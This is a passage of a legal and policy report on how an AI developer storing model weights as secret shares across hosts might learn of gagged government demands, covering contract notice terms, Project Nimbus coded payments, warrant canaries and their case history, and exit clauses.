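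Verizon now promises to consult senior managers before disclosing a member's records, check that investigators really want them, notify the member as far as the law allows, and challenge any gag order in court. According to Dick Durbin's office in *Durbin Questions Telecommunication Witnesses During Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing On Arctic Frost* (2026), the senator asked what made the new process enforceable, and Miller replied that it rested on an agreement with the Sergeant at Arms. T-Mobile's lawyer said his company was making similar changes voluntarily.

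An AI developer is in a weaker position than the Senate was, because it cannot remove a gag by passing a law. Congress could do that for its own data, and the Senate's contract still failed because there was no list of phone numbers.

### Google's contract with The New York Times

A notice term worked better for The New York Times, which used Google for its email. In January 2021, prosecutors investigating a leak obtained a court order, with a gag, for records of four Times reporters' emails. The order covered who had written to whom and when, but not the contents. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the newspaper's contract required Google to notify it of government demands, and that notice allowed the Times to fight back.

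The Times gave a more detailed account in June 2021. Google did not hand over the records, and reportedly cited its contract when it resisted keeping the order secret from the newspaper. In early March, prosecutors agreed to change the gag so that one of the newspaper's lawyers, David McCraw, could learn of the order. The gag then barred McCraw from telling the reporters or their editors. A few executives later learned of the order too. In early June, the Justice Department dropped the demand and the gag ended.

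The contract term gave Google a respectable reason to delay and prosecutors a reason to accept a compromise. It did not override the gag, and Google did not secretly tip off its customer. Politics may also have helped, since a new administration had taken office in January and President Biden publicly condemned the seizure of reporters' records in May. Prosecutors may be less willing to compromise over an AI company's weights.

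An owner can still prepare for a similar compromise with a contract that names a lawyer, preferably outside the company, and requires the host to ask the court for permission to tell that person. A judge may be more willing to allow this than notice to the whole company. The lawyer could then contest the demand but could not tell the engineers to refresh the shares, so the owner would still need scheduled refreshes.

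### Project Nimbus and coded notice

Israel took a different approach to gag orders in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon signed in 2021 to provide the Israeli government with cloud and AI services. On October 29, 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian reported on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. According to +972, Israeli officials feared that a foreign court might order the companies to hand over Israel's data and forbid them to disclose it.

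The contract reportedly dealt with this by requiring payments called "special compensation". If a company handed over Israeli data under a gag order, it had to pay Israel within 24 hours of the transfer. The amount in shekels was the dialling code of the country that received the data, followed by enough zeros to make four digits. A disclosure to the United States (+1) meant 1,000 shekels, and one to Italy (+39) meant 3,900. If the company concluded that the gag order prevented it from identifying even the country, it had to pay 100,000 shekels, or about $30,000.

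The code is slightly ambiguous because Canada and the United States share a dialling code, but Israel would still learn most of what it needed to know. The payment would not protect the data, because it came after the transfer. The same signal would be more useful to an owner whose weights are split into shares. If one host in a 2-of-3 split sent a coded payment, the owner could refresh the shares the same day, before the government reached a second host.

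Neither company answered questions about whether it had ever used the code. Amazon denied having any "processes in place to circumvent our confidentiality obligations" under binding orders. Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong". A spokesperson for Israel's finance ministry said it was baseless to suggest that Israel compels companies to break the law. None of the three clearly denied in these statements that the contract contains the clause.

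A former US government lawyer told The Guardian that the scheme was "awfully cute" and doubted that a court would be sympathetic. Several other legal experts said it was clever and might comply with the letter of the law but not its spirit. According to the documents, Israeli officials themselves noted that their demands "might collide" with American law and leave the companies to choose between "violating the contract or violating their legal obligations".

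#### Why a coded payment is still a disclosure

The company could argue that the payment does not violate a gag under section 2705(b), which forbids it to "notify" anyone that a warrant exists, because paying a bill is not a statement. It might add that Congress explicitly bans indirect notice when it intends to. A law about bank officers and grand jury subpoenas, 18 U.S.C. 1510(b), applies to anyone who "directly or indirectly" notifies a customer, and section 2705(b) does not contain those words.

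This argument is weak because people can notify each other without words if both sides know what the signal means, and here the contract defines it. A payment of 1,000 shekels has no commercial purpose that would explain its size, and it arrives only when a company has handed over data under a gag. The 100,000-shekel fallback hides the country but still reveals that a demand exists, which is what a gag normally keeps secret.

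A host that sent such a payment could face punishment for contempt of court if a judge had issued the gag. Depending on the kind of demand, it could also commit one of several federal crimes, each with a maximum sentence of five years in prison:

| Section of title 18, U.S. Code | What it forbids | Would it fit a coded payment about a share? |
|---|---|---|
| 1510(e) | Knowingly breaking the gag on a national security letter, with intent to obstruct an investigation or court proceeding | Yes, if the payment revealed a letter seeking the owner's account details |
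| 2232(c) | Warning someone before a search or seizure, in order to prevent it | Not if the payment follows the disclosure |
| 2232(d) | Revealing a federal wiretap, in order to obstruct it | Rarely, because a stored share is not a live communication |
| 2232(e) | Revealing electronic surveillance under FISA, in order to obstruct it | Possibly, if the surveillance is still going on |

Subsections (d) and (e) of section 2232 apply even if officials have applied for permission but not yet received it, and they also cover attempts to give notice. Under all four provisions, prosecutors would have to prove the host's purpose. The host could say that it paid because its contract required it to and that it did not care what the owner did next. That would be hard to believe if the contract also had a procedure for refreshing shares after a payment. Contempt would be easier to prove, because prosecutors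 would only need to show that the host willfully disobeyed a clear order.

An owner that negotiated the code would also be taking a risk, because prosecutors could charge it with conspiracy and use the clause as evidence of what both sides intended. Israel, as a foreign state, can probably ignore such a threat, but an AI developer with American staff and customers cannot. The code also becomes much less useful once anyone leaks it, because a judge who knows about it can expressly forbid the payment in the gag order. A warrant canary is meant to avoid some of these problems. The owner learns of a demand when the host stops making a regular statement.

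## Warrant canaries: how they work and whether they are lawful

A warrant canary is a regularly published statement that a company has not received any legal demand that it would have to keep secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supports the practice, gave a similar definition in a 2014 guide. If the company stops publishing the statement, readers infer that it has received a secret demand. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground, which fell ill from carbon monoxide before the miners did.

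### How a canary works

artist.tools' *Warrant canary* (2026) is a typical example. On July 13, 2026, the online service stated that it had received no subpoenas, warrants, national security letters or other confidential demands, and that it was not under a gag order. It promised an update by October 1, and added that readers could assume it had received such a demand if it missed that date.

The host of a weight share could do the same for an owner:

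1. The host publishes a dated statement that it has received no secret demand, and gives the date of the next statement.
2. An employee signs the statement with a private cryptographic key. With the matching public key, the owner can check that the holder of the private key approved this exact text.
3. The host repeats this on schedule, and the owner's software checks each statement.
4. A government serves an order on the host, with a gag.
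5. The next date passes without a new statement.
6. The owner infers that an order may have arrived, and refreshes the shares.

The signature stops someone who takes over the host's website from forging a statement. It doesn't prove that the statement is true or that the employee signed it freely.

A missing statement is also fairly weak evidence of a secret order. Suppose that in any month there is a 1% chance that the host forgets to publish and a 0.1% chance that an order arrives. If a statement is missing, the chance that an order is the reason is only about 9%. The owner should refresh anyway, because a needless refresh does far less harm than losing the model.

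The schedule matters more, because an order could go unnoticed for up to 80 days with a gap as long as the one artist.tools chose. That may be long enough for a government to find a second host and reach the threshold of a 2-of-3 split.

### Removing a statement, letting it lapse and sending a signal

A dated canary is legally safer than an undated one. If a host's website says "We have never received a secret order", the statement becomes false as soon as an order arrives. The host must then delete it, and a prosecutor can point to the deletion as something the host did after receiving the gag order. A statement that begins "As of July 13" stays true, so the host can leave it online and not publish another.

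A coded message, such as the payments in the Project Nimbus contract, requires the host to do something new once the order arrives. Supporters of canaries say that silence is different because the host does nothing. But silence can also carry a message if both sides agree beforehand what it means. For example, if an executive agrees to phone a broker every day at noon unless a takeover is about to happen, a missed call tips off the broker. artist.tools has told its readers just as plainly how to interpret a missed update.

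### The American argument and its weak points

The argument that a host may let its canary lapse has four steps:

1. A government may sometimes compel silence.
2. It may only rarely compel speech.
3. It may not compel a false statement.
4. A host that has received an order may therefore stop publishing its canary.

#### Compelled silence

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has upheld the gag on national security letters, as its opinion in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023) explains. The court applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it has narrowly tailored a restriction on speech to a compelling interest.

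The gag on a national security letter forbids the recipient to "disclose to any person" that the FBI has sought information. Supporters of canaries may concede too much if they accept that a lapsed canary discloses that fact. A valid gag would then already forbid the lapse, and the rest of their argument would have to overcome the gag.

#### Compelled speech

The second step relies on *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977). George Maynard, a Jehovah's Witness, covered the motto "Live Free or Die" on his New Hampshire license plates and spent 15 days in jail. The Supreme Court held that the state could not make him display it, because the First Amendment protects "the right to refrain from speaking at all".

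But New Hampshire wanted Maynard to display an opinion, and its reasons were weak: the motto helped police identify cars and encouraged state pride. A canary is a statement of fact, and governments compel people to state facts all the time, for example in tax returns and court testimony. EFF acknowledges that courts have sometimes upheld compulsory warnings on cigarette packs. A judge would take the secrecy of a national security investigation far more seriously than state pride.

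#### Compelled lies

The third step is harder to answer because, as EFF points out, cases that allow compelled speech tend to require that it be true. Planned Parenthood, for instance, challenged a rule requiring doctors to tell patients seeking abortions about an increased risk of suicidal thoughts. It lost because it had not shown that the statement was untruthful, misleading or irrelevant.

Wexler (2014) argued in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* that a court should apply strict scrutiny if the government forces a company to publish a false canary. The government might then lose on narrow tailoring, because it already let companies report national security demands in broad numerical bands and could let this company do the same.

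Strict scrutiny does not ban compelled lies, however, and Wexler's argument has lost some force since 2014. Courts had not yet settled which test applied to gags, so compelling a false canary might have faced a stricter test than imposing a gag. The Ninth Circuit now applies strict scrutiny to both individual gags and limits on reporting, and the government has passed the test each time. Wexler also conceded that a court that upheld a gag under the toughest rules would probably uphold a false canary needed to make the gag work. Bands would be a less effective substitute, because the government most wants to hide the change from no demands to one.

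#### From "need not lie" to "may stop"

Even if a government can't force a host to lie, a court might still punish the host for setting up a system in which silence reveals an order, because judges usually consider intent. The security expert Bruce Schneier predicted in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died* (2016) that "this sort of high-school trick won't fool judges for a minute", but added that canaries seemed to be working so far.

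The host's best reply is that it stopped publishing the statement to avoid deceiving its customers, and that any inference they drew was their own. EFF makes a similar point about obstruction of justice, arguing that a company that publishes a canary wants to contribute to public debate, not to harm an investigation. This is believable for a company that addresses the general public, but much less so for a host whose contract calls for the owner to refresh its shares within an hour of a missed statement.

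EFF advises a company that receives a secret order to hire a lawyer and ask a court to rule that it need not publish false information. To leave time for this, EFF suggests waiting at least a few months between the period a canary covers and its publication. That delay is sensible for an email company, but an owner of model weights needs to know about an order within days, because the government could use the delay to reach the threshold.

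### Twitter v. Garland and the reporting bands

No American court has published a ruling on whether a company may let a canary lapse, or whether the government may make it publish a false one. EFF wrote in 2014 that no case had upheld canaries yet, and that was still true in early December 2026. The closest ruling is *Twitter v. Garland*.

In April 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a draft report on the national security letters and FISA orders it had received in the second half of 2013. It wanted to publish exact numbers, including zero where that was true, or narrow ranges such as 1–24. The FBI replied in September that the report contained classified information, and Twitter sued the following month.

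While the case was pending, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act. Its reporting bands come in four versions, and a company under a national security gag can choose among them:

| How often | What the company counts | Width of each band | Lowest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | Letters, FISA orders for contents and other FISA orders separately, with some further detail | 1,000 | 0–999 |
| Twice a year | The same three categories separately | 500 | 0–499 |
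| Twice a year | All national security demands together | 250 | 0–249 |
| Once a year | All national security demands together | 100 | 0–99 |

The lowest band in every reporting option starts at zero. The Ninth Circuit gave the example of a company that has received one FISA order for contents, three other FISA orders and no national security letters. Under the second option, the company would report 0–499 in each category and could not reveal that it had received no letters. So on the court's reading, a FISA order can force a host to drop a canary about national security letters even though the canary is still true.

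Twitter lost the case in March 2023. FBI official Jay Tabb had told the court that exact figures would help adversaries learn which services the government was watching. He specifically objected to revealing whether a company had received a particular type of demand at all. The court relied mainly on classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers could not see, although one of the three judges thought the public evidence was enough. EFF called the decision "a new low in judicial deference to classification and national security". The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in January 2024 (Robertson, *Supreme court rejects x twitter garland fbi surveillance transparency lawsuit*).

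The ruling weakens the legal case for canaries because the court accepted that the government has a compelling reason to hide whether a company has received zero demands or one. The court also thought that the gag only stopped Twitter from repeating information the government had given it. Wexler had argued that canaries undermine this reasoning, since a company with a canary was already speaking before any demand arrived. The government can answer that the canary statement became false only because of its demand. The court did not have to decide whether the government can force a company to lie, because nobody asked Twitter to publish a false number.

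The bands also give hosts a new argument. A company that has received nothing is under no gag and can say "none". Once it receives its first national security demand, the Act expressly allows it to report "0–99". A host that switches from "none" to "0–99" has used wording that Congress approved, yet readers can infer that it has received a demand. EFF noticed that the government's earlier bands allowed the same inference, because only a company that had received a demand had to use them.

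No court has tested this argument, and it would rarely help an owner in time. The 0–99 report must cover a year that ended at least a year before publication. The 0–249 report can cover the previous 180 days, but even that is too slow to protect a 2-of-3 split.

### Stricter rules in Australia and Britain

In Australia, even a canary's first statement can be illegal. The country's security and police agencies need a journalist information warrant before they search a journalist's phone and internet records to identify a source. Anyone who discloses information about the "existence or non-existence" of such a warrant can go to prison for two years. A phone company therefore commits an offence by truthfully saying it has received none, and the American argument about the right to stop speaking does not help it.

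The same words appear in the rules on ordinary authorisations for phone and internet records. None of these powers covers the contents of a stored file, so an agency couldn't use them to obtain a share. The secrecy rule in the 2018 law on technical assistance and capability notices also covers the non-existence of a notice, but the law lets a company publish the total number it received over a period of at least six months. A host in Australia should take legal advice before publishing any canary that mentions these notices.

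British law gives a host more freedom to speak before an order arrives. The secrecy rule in section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* binds only a company that has received a technical capability notice, so a company without one can say so. Once a notice arrives, the secretary of state can ask a court for an injunction against disclosure. Against a company outside the United Kingdom, the section allows this only for notices connected with interception or communications data, so it does not cover a notice connected only with equipment interference, the power most likely to reach a stored share. British law has no close equivalent of *Wooley*. The Human Rights Act protects free expression but makes an exception for national security.

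#### Automatic warnings

Wexler expected companies to replace written canaries with technical ones, which she called "disclosure by design". A host could install a tripwire that alerts the owner whenever anyone reads the share. If the host disables the tripwire to obey an order, a third party that tests it regularly will notice. To prevent this, the government would have to ban the design before any order existed, which Wexler thought would be harder to justify under the First Amendment.

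Britain has a rule for almost exactly this situation. Under section 54 (*Tipping-off*) of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, a person who reveals a secret demand for an encryption key can go to prison for up to five years. The person has a defence if they show that software designed to warn that a key is no longer secure made the disclosure entirely by itself, and that they could not reasonably have been expected to prevent it after receiving the demand. The Act's official notes describe the defence in similar terms.

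The section covers demands for keys, so it would not normally apply to a share, but it is a useful guide to how a British court might think. Under it, a host that could have switched off the warning but chose not to would have no defence. By the same logic, a host that could easily have published one more statement would struggle to argue that its canary lapsed by itself.

### The European conditions

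European regulators take a more favorable view of canaries. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, discusses them in its Recommendations 01/2020, finalized in June 2021. The recommendations concern personal data sent outside the EU, but an owner of weights can borrow from them. The Board suggests that the company receiving the data publish a signed statement at least every 24 hours. It considers this an effective safeguard only if:

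- the law of the recipient's country permits this passive form of notice
- the sender monitors the statements automatically
- the recipient keeps its signing key safe
- the law of that country cannot force the recipient to issue false statements.

An owner can arrange the monitoring and check the key's security, but nobody can yet promise that an American host meets the two legal conditions, because no court has ruled on either.

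The Board suggests that requiring several signatures, or having someone outside the country issue the canary, may help. With several signers, a false statement is harder to compel because any one of them can refuse. A foreign signer is less useful than it seems, because someone in Zurich who signs for a host in Virginia has to know whether an order has arrived. If the host's lawyer confirms each morning that none has, stopping those confirmations would signal an order in the same way a canary does, and an American gag order covers that signal too. If the signer doesn't ask, the statement is no evidence that the host hasn't received an order.

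### Public and private canaries

The European recommendations describe a canary addressed to the customer. An owner of weights would probably also want a private statement that the host has received no demand for the owner's share. Such a statement is much more informative than a public canary, which also makes it harder to defend.

Suppose a host has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of becoming the subject of a secret demand. If the host's public canary lapses after a single demand, each customer has only a 0.1% chance of being the target. The canary also has about a 57% chance of lapsing within the first month and is almost certain to lapse within a year. Once it lapses, the host can't restart it without changing its wording, for example to cover only the latest month.

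With three customers, the chance that the host receives any demand in a given year is only about 3%, so the canary could go decades without lapsing. When it does lapse, each customer has a one-in-three chance of being the target. If a private canary lapses, the customer knows it is the target, unless the host forgot to renew the canary.

A judge would see a private canary as very close to a notice. It reaches the one person the gag is meant to keep uninformed, and because it contributes nothing to public debate, the host loses its best explanation for having it. The wording of some laws also supports this view. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* makes it an offence for a telecommunications operator to tell a person, without reasonable excuse, about a requirement to disclose communications data "relating to that person". A private canary fits those words much better than a public one does,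 but the offence covers only communications data, not the contents of a share.

As a compromise, a host that serves perhaps twenty owners could publish a canary that covers only weight shares. If the canary lapsed, each owner would face a 5% chance of being the target, and all twenty could refresh their shares as a precaution. The host could also claim more credibly that it was informing the public. The canary would still be a risk, and a gag that expressly forbids the host to change its regular statements would probably defeat it unless the host persuaded a court to intervene.

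### If the host keeps publishing a false canary

A host that has received an order might keep publishing its usual statement even though it is now false. Suppose the government takes one share in March, the host publishes the statement in April, and the government takes a second share in May. The government can then reconstruct the model from the two shares. If the host had let the statement lapse in April, that would have prompted a refresh and made the March share useless.

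Whether the owner can recover anything depends on why the host lied. If an American court ordered the host to keep publishing the canary, and New York law governs the contract, the host probably has the same excuse as it does for handing over the share. It could also argue that the false statement was "assistance" to the government, and the Stored Communications Act may protect it from being sued for that. Under an English-law contract, the host could be liable, because the High Court held in *Litasco* that the main excuse for foreign illegality does not cover foreign court orders.

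A host that lies on its own initiative is in a weaker position. The gag barred it from revealing the order but did not require it to publish anything, and it could have asked the court what to do. If the contract promised truthful statements, the host has broken it. The owner may also have a fraud claim, since the host knew the statement was false and expected the owner to rely on it. New York courts generally refuse to let a liability cap protect a company from its own intentional wrongdoing, so a fraud claim could be worth far more than an ordinary contract claim. The host would reply that it feared contempt of court, and many judges would have some sympathy.

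The contract can reduce this uncertainty by forbidding the host to publish a statement it knows to be false, unless a binding order expressly requires it to. The contract should also let the host stop publishing at any time, for any reason, without breach. A lapse then looks less like an agreed signal, but it is also harder to interpret. The owner should keep refreshing its shares on schedule even when every statement arrives on time, because it can't tell a false canary from a true one.

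## How warrant canaries have worked in practice

Companies have published canaries since at least 2006, when the storage company rsync.net began posting one. When a well-known canary has disappeared or changed, the public has usually not learned why.

| Publisher | What changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2014 | A denial of Patriot Act orders was missing from two reports | Never resolved |
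| Pinterest, 2015 | "0" national security requests became "0–249" | Never resolved, though a request is likely |
| Reddit, 2016 | A denial of national security requests was missing from the yearly report | Never resolved |
| Riseup, 2016 | The quarterly statement was overdue | Confirmed signal: two sealed warrants and a gag |
| SpiderOak, 2018 | A transparency report took the place of a signed statement | Never resolved: the company denied receiving an order |
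| Ethereum Foundation, 2019 | The canary vanished from the website by mistake | False alarm |
| Ethereum Foundation, 2024 | The canary vanished from the website | Confirmed signal: a confidential state inquiry |
| Internet Security Research Group, 2026 | "0" national security requests became "0–249" | Never resolved |

### Changes that nobody has explained

Apple's first transparency report, in November 2013, ended with a canary, as EFF noted at the time. Apple wrote that it had never received an order under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government was then using to collect phone records in bulk. In September 2014 the news site GigaOm noticed that this sentence was missing from the next two reports, and suggested that Apple had received such an order. But Techdirt's *Did Apple Keep Or Remove Its Warrant Canary Concerning PATRIOT Act Requests?* (2014) reports that the privacy researcher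 Christopher Soghoian had found that Apple still denied receiving "any orders for bulk data", which seemed to mean much the same thing.

The government's reporting rules can require a company to drop a denial that is still true, and Apple may have had to do this. Just Security's *Bye-Bye Birdie* explains that the rules began with a January 2014 settlement between the government and Google, Microsoft and other companies. Apple had been taking part in PRISM, a section 702 program, since 2012, according to leaked slides cited in emptywheel's *About Apple’s Dead Warrant Canary*.

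Reddit's broader canary, published in January 2015, stated that the company had never received a national security letter, a FISA order or any other classified request for user information. Its next report, 14 months later, omitted that statement. Schneier wrote that Reddit had received a national security letter, while Just Security said it "probably" had. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote only that "we're treading a fine line" even with canaries, and linked to a brief that Reddit and other companies had filed in support of Twitter's lawsuit. Techdirt's *Reddit's Warrant Canary On National Security Letters… Disappears* points out that the companies had called the right to publish such denials unclear in that brief, so Reddit may just have become more cautious.

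A changed number can be more informative than a missing sentence. Pinterest reported "National Security: 0" from 2013, then switched to "0–249" in 2015. EFF thought the change strongly implied that Pinterest had received a demand and could no longer report zero.

The same change appeared this year at the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. ISRG's *Legal Transparency Report* (2025) listed "0" for national security process in the first half of 2025, and its *Legal Transparency Report* (2026) listed "0–249" for the second half. Users discussed the change in a forum thread, *ISRG may have received a National Security Letter or FISA Court Order?*, but did not settle what it meant. One argued that the range must mean at least one demand. Another remembered that ISRG had always used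 the range, but the earlier report shows that it did not for the first half of 2025.

ISRG also changed the wording of its table at the same time, from requests "we received" to requests "with which we complied". Read literally, the new table leaves out any demand that ISRG is still fighting. An owner of weight shares needs to know about those demands, so its contract should use the word "received".

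SpiderOak, a backup company, published a canary every six months. One employee wrote and signed it, then two others in different parts of the world added their signatures. On August 3, 2018 the company announced that a transparency report would replace it. Boing Boing (2018) wrote that the canary had "worked exactly as it was supposed to". The company itself, as quoted by PiunikaWeb, said that the signing took too long because the signers kept their keys on secure offline machines.

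Schneier (2018), in *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, thought that SpiderOak either had received a national security letter and now had to pretend otherwise, or had misunderstood how canaries work. In the comments, a SpiderOak employee wrote that the company had received no letter, warrant or subpoena. Another reader doubted that an ordinary employee would know if it had. SpiderOak's explanation is plausible, but a company under a secret order could have given the same one. A host that wants to change its canary should publish the old and new versions side by side for a few months, so that nobody mistakes the change for a lapse.

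### Two confirmed signals

Riseup, a collective in Seattle, provided email to about 150,000 users, many of them political activists. In its canary, it denied having received a secret subpoena, installed a back door or disclosed any user's communications to a third party. It promised to update the canary about once a quarter. The last update was dated August 16, 2016, and by late November users were speculating about a secret national security order. Some also saw hidden messages in Riseup's tweets.

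Riseup's irregular schedule made it hard to interpret the missing update to its canary. The Intercept (2016) found that Riseup had updated the canary ten times, at intervals from just over two months to more than four, so the new statement was not yet unusually late. A member of the collective agreed that it was "a bad system". Riseup denied receiving any national security order but would not say whether it had received other requests since August.

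Riseup (2017) explained the lapse on February 16, six months after its last canary. It had obeyed two sealed FBI warrants after exhausting its legal options. One concerned the contact address of a group that extorted money by threatening to knock websites offline, and the other concerned an account used for ransomware. A gag had covered both warrants. Because the canary was so broad, Riseup believed any new version would have violated the gag.

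Riseup's users were right that it was under a secret order but wrong about what kind. It had gone silent because of two ordinary criminal investigations, just as it would have under an order to spy on everyone. Riseup concluded that it had frightened people unnecessarily, and limited its new canary to events that could compromise its users' security.

The Ethereum Foundation, a Swiss nonprofit that supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, stated on its website that no agency anywhere had contacted it in a way that required secrecy. A developer removed this canary on February 26, 2024, and explicitly disclosed the inquiry in an accompanying note. The Block's *Ethereum Foundation has received a confidential inquiry from a state authority* (2024) quotes the note as citing "a voluntary enquiry from a state authority that included a requirement for confidentiality".

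Even so, the news took more than three weeks to spread. Blockworks' *Ethereum Foundation removes warrant canary after ‘voluntary enquiry from a state authority’* reports that the foundation had removed the canary once before, by mistake, in 2019. The foundation did not name the authority or the subject of the inquiry. The US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating Ethereum around that time and later closed its investigation, but nobody has established a connection between that investigation and the inquiry.

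### Why Canary Watch closed

In 2015 EFF and four partners, including the Freedom of the Press Foundation and the Calyx Institute, set up a website called Canary Watch to track warrant canaries. It listed 11 canaries at launch and almost 70 when it closed in May 2016. EFF said the project had achieved its goals and that no government had asked the partners to shut it down.

EFF's account of the year's work suggests a more practical reason. Companies published canaries in so many formats, including web pages, PDFs and images, that software could not easily monitor them. Some canaries moved to new addresses without warning, some were updated days or weeks late, and some disappeared and came back unchanged, which caused "numerous false alarms". A later project, NLnet's *Canarytail*, was meant to standardize and automate canaries, but the planned work never took place.

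An owner of weight shares can avoid most of these problems because it has only a few hosts to monitor and can negotiate with each. The contract should fix the canary's exact text, file format, address and hour of publication. It should also require the signed text to include its date and something nobody could have known earlier, such as that morning's headlines. The owner's software can then check each statement, so a lapse won't go unnoticed for weeks.

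### Prosecutions, and failures nobody can see

No prosecution over a canary has become public. Riseup is the best test so far, because it openly blamed its canary's lapse on a gag order and no charges are known to have followed. This is only mildly reassuring for a host, because prosecutors have a good reason to avoid a public case that would confirm a secret order, and a judge could deal with contempt of court in a sealed proceeding. Prosecutors would also be more tempted to pursue a host that had privately arranged to warn one customer than they were to pursue Riseup.

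The public record also leaves out every canary that a company kept publishing after it received an order, because readers would see an ordinary statement, on time and correctly signed. IVPN, a VPN company, warns on its own canary page that someone could coerce it into signing a false one. The two confirmed signals therefore don't show how often canaries work. Only the companies and governments involved know how many publishers received secret orders and kept publishing their canaries, so nobody else can calculate a failure rate.

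### How much a missing statement tells the owner

An owner can still estimate how likely it is that a host whose canary lapses has received a secret order. Suppose 2% of 1,000 hosts, or 20, receive an order this year and all 20 let their canaries lapse. If 5% of the other 980, or 49 hosts, miss a statement by accident, there are 69 lapses in total. Twenty of those follow an order, so the chance that any given lapse does is about 29%.

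Now suppose that half of the hosts with orders keep publishing their canaries, whether by choice or under compulsion. Then only 10 of 59 lapses follow an order, or about 17%. Of the 941 canaries that stay intact, 10 belong to hosts that have received an order. An intact canary therefore lowers the owner's estimate from 2% to about 1%, which is too little to justify skipping a scheduled refresh.

The owner can't do much about compelled hosts that keep publishing their statements, but it can reduce accidental lapses. If only 0.5% of hosts without orders missed a statement, a host that missed one would have a 67% chance of being under an order, even if half of the compelled hosts kept publishing.

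### How often a host should renew its canary

Yearly or half-yearly statements are much too slow. If Reddit did receive a letter, it could have arrived up to 14 months before readers noticed anything. ISRG publishes each report three months after the half-year it covers, so a demand that arrived in early July 2025 would not have affected a report until nine months later.

A host can copy a stored file within hours, so even a daily canary may warn the owner too late unless the order gives the host days to comply or the host contests it. With a 2-of-3 split, a warning still helps if it arrives before the government obtains a second share. If the government serves an order on one host and takes two weeks to find another, a weekly canary is fast enough, but a monthly one may not be. If it serves two hosts on the same morning, the owner has only until the slower host complies to act.

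More frequent statements also mean more accidents. Suppose the host has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing any given statement, a 2% yearly chance of receiving an order, and always lets the canary lapse if it does:

| Renewal | Longest wait for a missed statement | Chance of an accidental lapse in a year | Chance that a lapse means an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1 day | 31% | 6% |
| Weekly | 7 days | 5% | 29% |
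| Monthly | 1 month | 1.2% | 63% |
| Quarterly | 3 months | 0.4% | 84% |

The daily canary gives the least reliable signal but is still the best choice for weight shares, as long as refreshing them is easy. On these numbers, the owner would refresh the shares unnecessarily about once every three years. The owner could wait for two missed days in a row before taking more drastic steps, such as leaving the host. If accidental misses were independent, two in a row would be very rare, and the chance of an order would rise to about 98%. The real figure would be lower, because an illness or a broken server can easily last two days.

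SpiderOak's three signers, though, found it burdensome to sign a canary twice a year. The VPN company cryptostorm (2025) updates its canary by hand each quarter and warns readers that it "might be off by a day or two". A host could automate the signature, but after an order arrived the software would keep issuing a false statement until somebody switched it off, which carries the same legal risk as deleting an undated canary. An owner can probably expect at most one person signing by hand each day, with a trained substitute for holidays.

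### Wording that separates a demand for weights from other demands

Riseup's experience shows the risk of wording a canary broadly. A company that stores weight shares may receive ordinary requests about who pays for an account or who logged in, and these shouldn't stop it from renewing a canary meant to protect the weights.

Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects websites, uses several specific canary statements (Cloudflare, 2019). According to Slashdot's *Cloudflare Expands Its Government Warrant Canaries*, one states that the company "has never turned over our encryption or authentication keys" or those of its customers to anyone, and another denies that it has weakened its encryption at the request of law enforcement. Cloudflare reported that week that it had answered seven of 19 subpoenas, affecting 12 accounts, and it could still publish all of these statements. Windscribe,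 a Canadian VPN company, also lists encryption keys, back doors and user data separately in its daily canary. But it adds a line denying any gag order on these matters, so a gag on one routine request for user data could make that line false too.

Cloudflare's statement about keys has a weakness for an owner of weights. It concerns what the company has turned over, so it stays true until the disclosure has happened. ISRG's statement on back doors is a better model, because it denies any "request or demand of any kind, formal or informal". The same words in a host's canary would cover a phone call from an agent as well as a warrant. A host could publish two statements:

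- From June 1 to June 7, we received no request or demand of any kind, formal or informal, that would require us to disclose a customer's model weights or any share of them.
- In the same period, we received no request or demand to change how we store, refresh or delete such shares.

The first sentence would also cover a warrant for a customer's entire account, which would include the share. Neither sentence would cover a subpoena for billing records. The dates let the host resume publishing after a demand, but the companies that supported Twitter told the court it was unclear whether a company that had received a national security request could report zero for later periods.

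Precise wording can't prevent every false alarm. Under the government's reporting rules, a host that received a national security letter about a customer's billing records might have to stop denying that it had received a FISA order for a share. The canary would then lapse even though nobody had asked for the weights.

An owner also cannot rely on a host's ordinary transparency report instead. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2025 has separate sections for search warrants for stored content, national security process and requests under the CLOUD Act. These sections are divided by legal power rather than type of data, so a warrant for a weight share would appear with warrants for any other stored file. An AI developer's count of requests about its users would be no more helpful, because those requests are normally for conversations and account details. An owner that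 wants figures on weights should write that category into the contract, along with the reporting period and publication date.

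## Exit clauses and share-destruction clauses

Share refresh protects an owner even if a host's canary is false, but only if enough hosts erase their old shares. The owner may also want to remove its share from a host altogether. Erasing or removing a share is normally lawful, but can become a crime once a government is looking for it.

| Stage | May the owner withdraw its share? | May the host delete it? |
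|---|---|---|
| Before anyone expects an order | Yes | Yes, and the contract can require it |
| When someone expects an order | For ordinary business reasons, but not to defeat an investigation | At most on a schedule it already followed |
| After the host receives the order | An owner that doesn't know of the order can still ask | No, the host must keep a copy |
| After the government copies the share | Yes, with the same caution if the owner knows of the order | Only when its duty to preserve the share ends |

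### Before any order

OpenAI's rights to end its agreement with CoreWeave would not help against a secret disclosure. OpenAI would not know about the breach, and a host that can obey a warrant and keep storing the file has no reason to declare force majeure. An owner of weight shares should therefore ask for the right to withdraw any share on any day, without giving a reason or paying a fee. If the owner sometimes uses this right for ordinary reasons, such as a better price elsewhere, a later withdrawal reveals nothing about what the owner knows.

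The host should then erase the share promptly, but backups can delay this. Google's deletion process for cloud customers, for example, can take about six months. If an owner refreshes the shares every month but two hosts each keep six months of backups, a government can take old shares from the same month from both hosts and rebuild the model. The simplest solution is to exclude shares from backups, since the other two shares in a 2-of-3 split already serve as the backup.

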